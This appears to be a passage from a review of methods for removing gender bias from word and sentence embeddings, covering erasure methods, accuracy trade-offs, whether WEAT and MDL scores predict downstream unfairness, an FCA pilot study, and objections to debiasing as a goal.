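At rank 250, LEOPARD narrows the gap by about a third and keeps 70 percent accuracy. The correlation falls much further, so the remaining errors follow the stereotype less closely. Reducing the rank to 50 lowers accuracy by another 16 points and narrows the gap only slightly more.

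FaRM and KRaM have the smallest gaps in the table, but their classifiers' poor accuracy may be part of the reason. A classifier that answered "professor" for every biography would be right about 30 percent of the time and have no gap. INLP's result in the FaRM study, a gap of 0.096 at 77.8 percent accuracy, looks better than LEOPARD's at rank 250, but the comparison isn't fair because the original vectors had different gaps in the two studies.

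An experiment by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi is weak evidence that training for the task avoids the loss on harder texts than the ones they used. They trained BERT to predict professions with FaRM's penalty added, and it scored 99.9 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, with a TPR gap of 0.002. But BERT trained without the penalty also scored 99.9, with a gap of 0.001, so FaRM had almost no gap to close. Prost and colleagues' network reached only 82 percent accuracy on this kind of task. Scores near 100 suggest that the text gave the profession away, perhaps by including the job title.

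### Why removing gender lowers accuracy

If a vector contains no information about gender, any classifier that uses only the vector must predict each occupation at the same rate for women and men. When gender and occupation are related, these predictions cannot all be correct. In the example of 200 nurses and surgeons, suppose a classifier predicts "nurse" for half the women and half the men. At best, it correctly classifies 50 of the 80 female nurses and all 20 female surgeons, or 70 of the 100 women. The same limit applies to the men, so its accuracy cannot exceed 70 percent.

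The general rule is

(error rate for women) + (error rate for men) ≥ ½ Σ |p(y | woman) − p(y | man)|

where p(y | woman) is the share of women in occupation y. The right-hand side is half the parity difference of a perfect classifier. In the example it is 0.6, so the average error is at least 30 percent. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi explain FaRM's loss by this kind of trade-off, which they credit to Zhao and Gordon.

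Removing gender information also takes a useful clue away from an imperfect classifier. If a biography mentions only that someone works in a hospital, guessing the person's occupation from gender is right 80 percent of the time in the example, while guessing without gender is right half the time. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from stereotyping.

A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi predicted whether tweets were happy or sad and used FaRM to remove information about their dialect, which was either African-American or Standard American English. They varied how closely dialect and mood were related. At 50 percent in the table, dialect and mood are unrelated. At 80 percent, 80 percent of happy tweets and 20 percent of sad ones are in African-American English.

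| Happy tweets in African-American English | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FaRM | TPR gap, original | TPR gap, FaRM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 75.5% | 74.8% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 74.4% | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Erasure costs less than one point when dialect and mood are unrelated and more than eight when they are closely related.

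But for the biographies, the rule explains less of the loss in accuracy than it seems to. The occupation counts in Prost and colleagues' paper make the right-hand side about 0.23. (Their columns for women and men must be swapped, since they show 17,263 male nurses and 1,738 female ones.) A classifier without gender information could therefore reach almost 90 percent accuracy in principle. The original vectors gave only 80 percent, so the rule alone does not require a drop to 55 percent.

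Much of the loss probably occurs because the methods discard information without taking occupation into account. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment, LEOPARD at rank 150 hid gender slightly better than FaRM, with a probe accuracy of 55.9 percent against 58.8. It also preserved more profession accuracy, at 65.5 percent against 55.6. When Obliviator used occupation labels to guide erasure on DeepSeek vectors, the loss was mild, which also supports this explanation. Some loss is unavoidable for a classifier that is already nearly perfect, but a better method can avoid part of the loss seen so far.

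### Do embedding measures predict unfair decisions?

Testing a finished system takes more work than computing a WEAT score, so researchers would like the score to predict the system's behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether it does, using word2vec and fastText. To make embeddings less biased, they removed stereotyped sentences from the training text or moved words closer together or further apart after training. They reversed both methods to make embeddings more biased. They then used each version to train English coreference systems and English and Spanish hate speech detectors, and compared the WEAT scores with the systems' gaps in precision and recall.

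No relationship held across all conditions. In coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps for word2vec and none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT's correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers changed the vectors after training and negative when they changed the training text. The Spanish results for gender showed no positive correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

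They left out projection because they expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing what the system does. The study is therefore evidence about WEAT as a predictor and only indirect evidence about hard debiasing.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that WEAT's word lists explained its weak correlation with bias in applications. The standard lists compare subjects such as mathematics and the arts, whereas the coreference test is about occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao built 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and ran WEAT with words from the application tests. Its scores correlated with the coreference gaps at 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists.

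The match with hate speech remained poor even with words from the tweets, and correlations for gender and race were between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends directly on the links between occupations and pronouns that WEAT measures, whereas a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

The strong coreference result may show mainly that changing the vectors of occupation words affects decisions about those occupations, because Katô and Miyao changed the word lists both when they measured bias and when they altered the embeddings. This is a reason to debias with words that the application will use. Even with such words, F1 differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences when the WEAT score was zero.

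### Bias that the last layer restores

MDL predicts application bias better than WEAT, at least in language models. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained the language model RoBERTa on coreference and on occupation classification, using ordinary and debiased training data. They converted MDL to a compression rate by dividing the number of bits needed to send the gender labels without the vectors by the number needed with them. A higher rate means gender is easier to extract.

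In coreference, the compression rate explained 82 percent of the variation in the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. CEAT, a version of WEAT for language models, explained 25 percent. In occupation classification, the compression rate at first explained only about 5 percent of the variation in true positive rate gaps.

To find out why, Orgad and colleagues froze each trained model except for its last layer, which turns the vectors into predictions, and retrained that layer on the original data. The table shows the correlation between occupations' TPR gaps and their shares of women before and after retraining.

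| Training data | Compression rate | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies until every occupation had as many women as men seemed to reduce bias the most, but retraining restored most of it. The vectors still contained information about gender, which the last layer had learned not to use. In another run, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the last layer on balanced data. The correlation was just 0.15, although they had not debiased the vectors.

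After retraining, the compression rate explained 30 percent of the variation in this correlation and 45 percent of the variation in the total size of the gaps. It is a better warning sign than CEAT, but it does not replace testing a model's decisions. The model trained without gendered words had by far the lowest compression rate, yet its correlation after retraining was 0.71, only slightly below the ordinary model's 0.78. Orgad and colleagues note that they computed the compression rate on the same texts as the fairness measures, while CEAT used general words. This may have given the compression rate an advantage.

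These results weaken the argument for debiasing vectors. A classifier that uses biased vectors can still be fairly even-handed if its training data are balanced, and one trained on unbalanced data can use whatever gender information debiasing left behind. But the results also give a reason for debiasing, because people reuse the same vectors for new tasks, and a correction in one system's last layer does not carry over to the next.

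### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot study

Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) tested hard debiasing for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. Their note, *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, appeared in January 2025 and presents staff research, not official policy. They are concerned that if firms use embeddings in customer-service chatbots, financial advice and document search, two customers could get different results because they word the same question differently.

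The study covered GloVe, word2vec, vectors from the software package spaCy, and single-word vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and the sentence model SBERT. Dwyer and colleagues debiased each embedding six times in a row, once each for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background. They then used it to complete 95 analogies, such as "man is to senior as woman is to ...", and they themselves judged the answers.

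Biased answers from GloVe rose from 17 to 33 after debiasing, and incorrect answers rose from 33 to 66. The counts after debiasing add up to more than the 95 answers given, so some answers must have counted as both. Many of the new errors came from an embedding repeating one word. SpaCy's vectors, for example, gave "unemployed" for 10 of the analogies about rich and poor. Across all six embeddings, biased answers about gender fell only from 15 to 14.

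As in earlier studies, direct bias fell close to zero in most cases, but a classifier still recovered the old gender labels from debiased GloVe with 92 percent accuracy. WEAT showed no significant association of gender with work and family, even in the Google News vectors, where earlier researchers had reported a strong one. Dwyer and colleagues suspect this is because they used words such as *he* and *she* instead of first names.

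The study is reasonable evidence against applying hard debiasing to many attributes at once. Except in GPT-2, no bias direction explained more than 40 percent of the variance between its word pairs. Each round of debiasing therefore removed a poorly estimated direction, and the damage could accumulate. The study is weaker evidence about removing gender alone. Dwyer and colleagues did not test any application, and they recommend that later research examine outcomes for consumers.

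### Objections to debiasing as a goal

Some critics object that research on embeddings rarely explains who would be harmed and how. A 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues, cited by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, found that a third of papers on bias in language processing concerned embeddings and that work in the field was "rife with unstated assumptions". The closeness of *nurse* to *she* in an embedding does not hurt anyone by itself, and Orgad and colleagues consider such bias only theoretically harmful until a concrete task shows an effect.

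One reply is that some systems, like the search engine Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined, use the geometry directly and have no trained layer that could learn to ignore a stereotype. Another is that a system can also harm people by portraying them in a demeaning way, which differences in error rates do not capture. Both replies are sound, but they apply to particular uses. A lower WEAT score alone does not show that any of these harms decreased.

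A second objection is that this work treats gender as binary. The gender direction runs from *he* to *she*, and the biography data have only male and female labels. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their own use of binary labels excludes transgender people, and cite research in which coreference systems failed on gender-inclusive text. Erasure methods can handle more than two labels, but the third label in the GloVe experiments means "neutral word", not a third gender. Removing the difference between *he* and *she* does not address an association between *nonbinary* and unpleasant words, for example. That would require separate word lists and tests, and data in which people describe their own gender.

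Debiasing can also remove information that a system needs, such as a pronoun's gender in coreference. The biography classifier performed almost as well when *he* and *she* shared a vector, because a person's gender should not affect which occupation it predicts. Whether a system should use gender information therefore depends on the task. A firm can use the original vectors for one system and debiased vectors for another, but no single embedding will suit both.

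The most serious objection is that much of the bias enters after the embedding. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018 after it proved biased against women. The tool had learned from past CVs, most of them from men. Removing gender from the vector for *programmer* does not correct the examples a system learns from. Supporters of debiasing can reasonably answer that vectors and training data both need attention, as Orgad and colleagues advise, but they then give up the claim that clean vectors are enough.

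### Sentence embeddings and language models

Erasure methods transfer easily to sentence embeddings, as the experiments with BERT and DeepSeek show, because they need only fixed vectors and labels. Methods built on word lists transfer less well because a language model has no single vector for *nurse* to neutralise. When Dwyer and colleagues extracted one vector per word from GPT-2 and debiased them, the vectors gave "uncle" as the answer to every analogy about men and women.

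The gender information in a sentence vector may simply record what the text says, as when a biography uses *she*, whereas in the vector for *nurse* it is an association. Orgad and colleagues measured a compression rate of 5.61 on biographies for a RoBERTa model with random weights, which has learned no stereotypes. That was higher than the 4.12 for the model they had trained on occupations. A probe can therefore recover gender from a document without finding a stereotype, though a classifier can still misuse the information.

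Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used MDL to measure how easily gender could be extracted from each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and JINA, a model that turns documents into vectors for search. Gender became harder to extract through most of the layers, then easier, and was easiest to extract in the last. This is a problem for methods that debias only the input embedding, because later layers can recover gender from the surrounding words.

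They also found that debiasing sometimes reduced bias in a model's output while making gender easier to extract from its internal vectors. Tests of model output also gave conflicting results. In BERT, projection reduced the preference for stereotyped sentences from 58.0 to 53.4 percent, where 50 means no preference, but lowered the score on a test of gender neutrality from 63.9 to 60.5, where 100 is best. In RoBERTa, projection improved both scores. According to Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, debiasing during pretraining reduced the gender information encoded in a model more than debiasing afterwards.

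Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, trained an autoencoder on parallel transcripts of TED talks so that English, French, German and Dutch sentences with the same meaning would have similar codes. For the language model Aya-expanse, two existing debiasing methods worked better on these codes than on the model's own vectors, and their effects transferred better between languages.

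Zakizadeh and Pilehvar are most concerned about retrieval, in which a system compares document vectors to choose what a language model will read. If the vectors for CVs encode gender, a search for engineers could favour men before the language model reads any CVs. A chatbot's own answers depend less directly on such vectors, because its final layers and later training also shape them.
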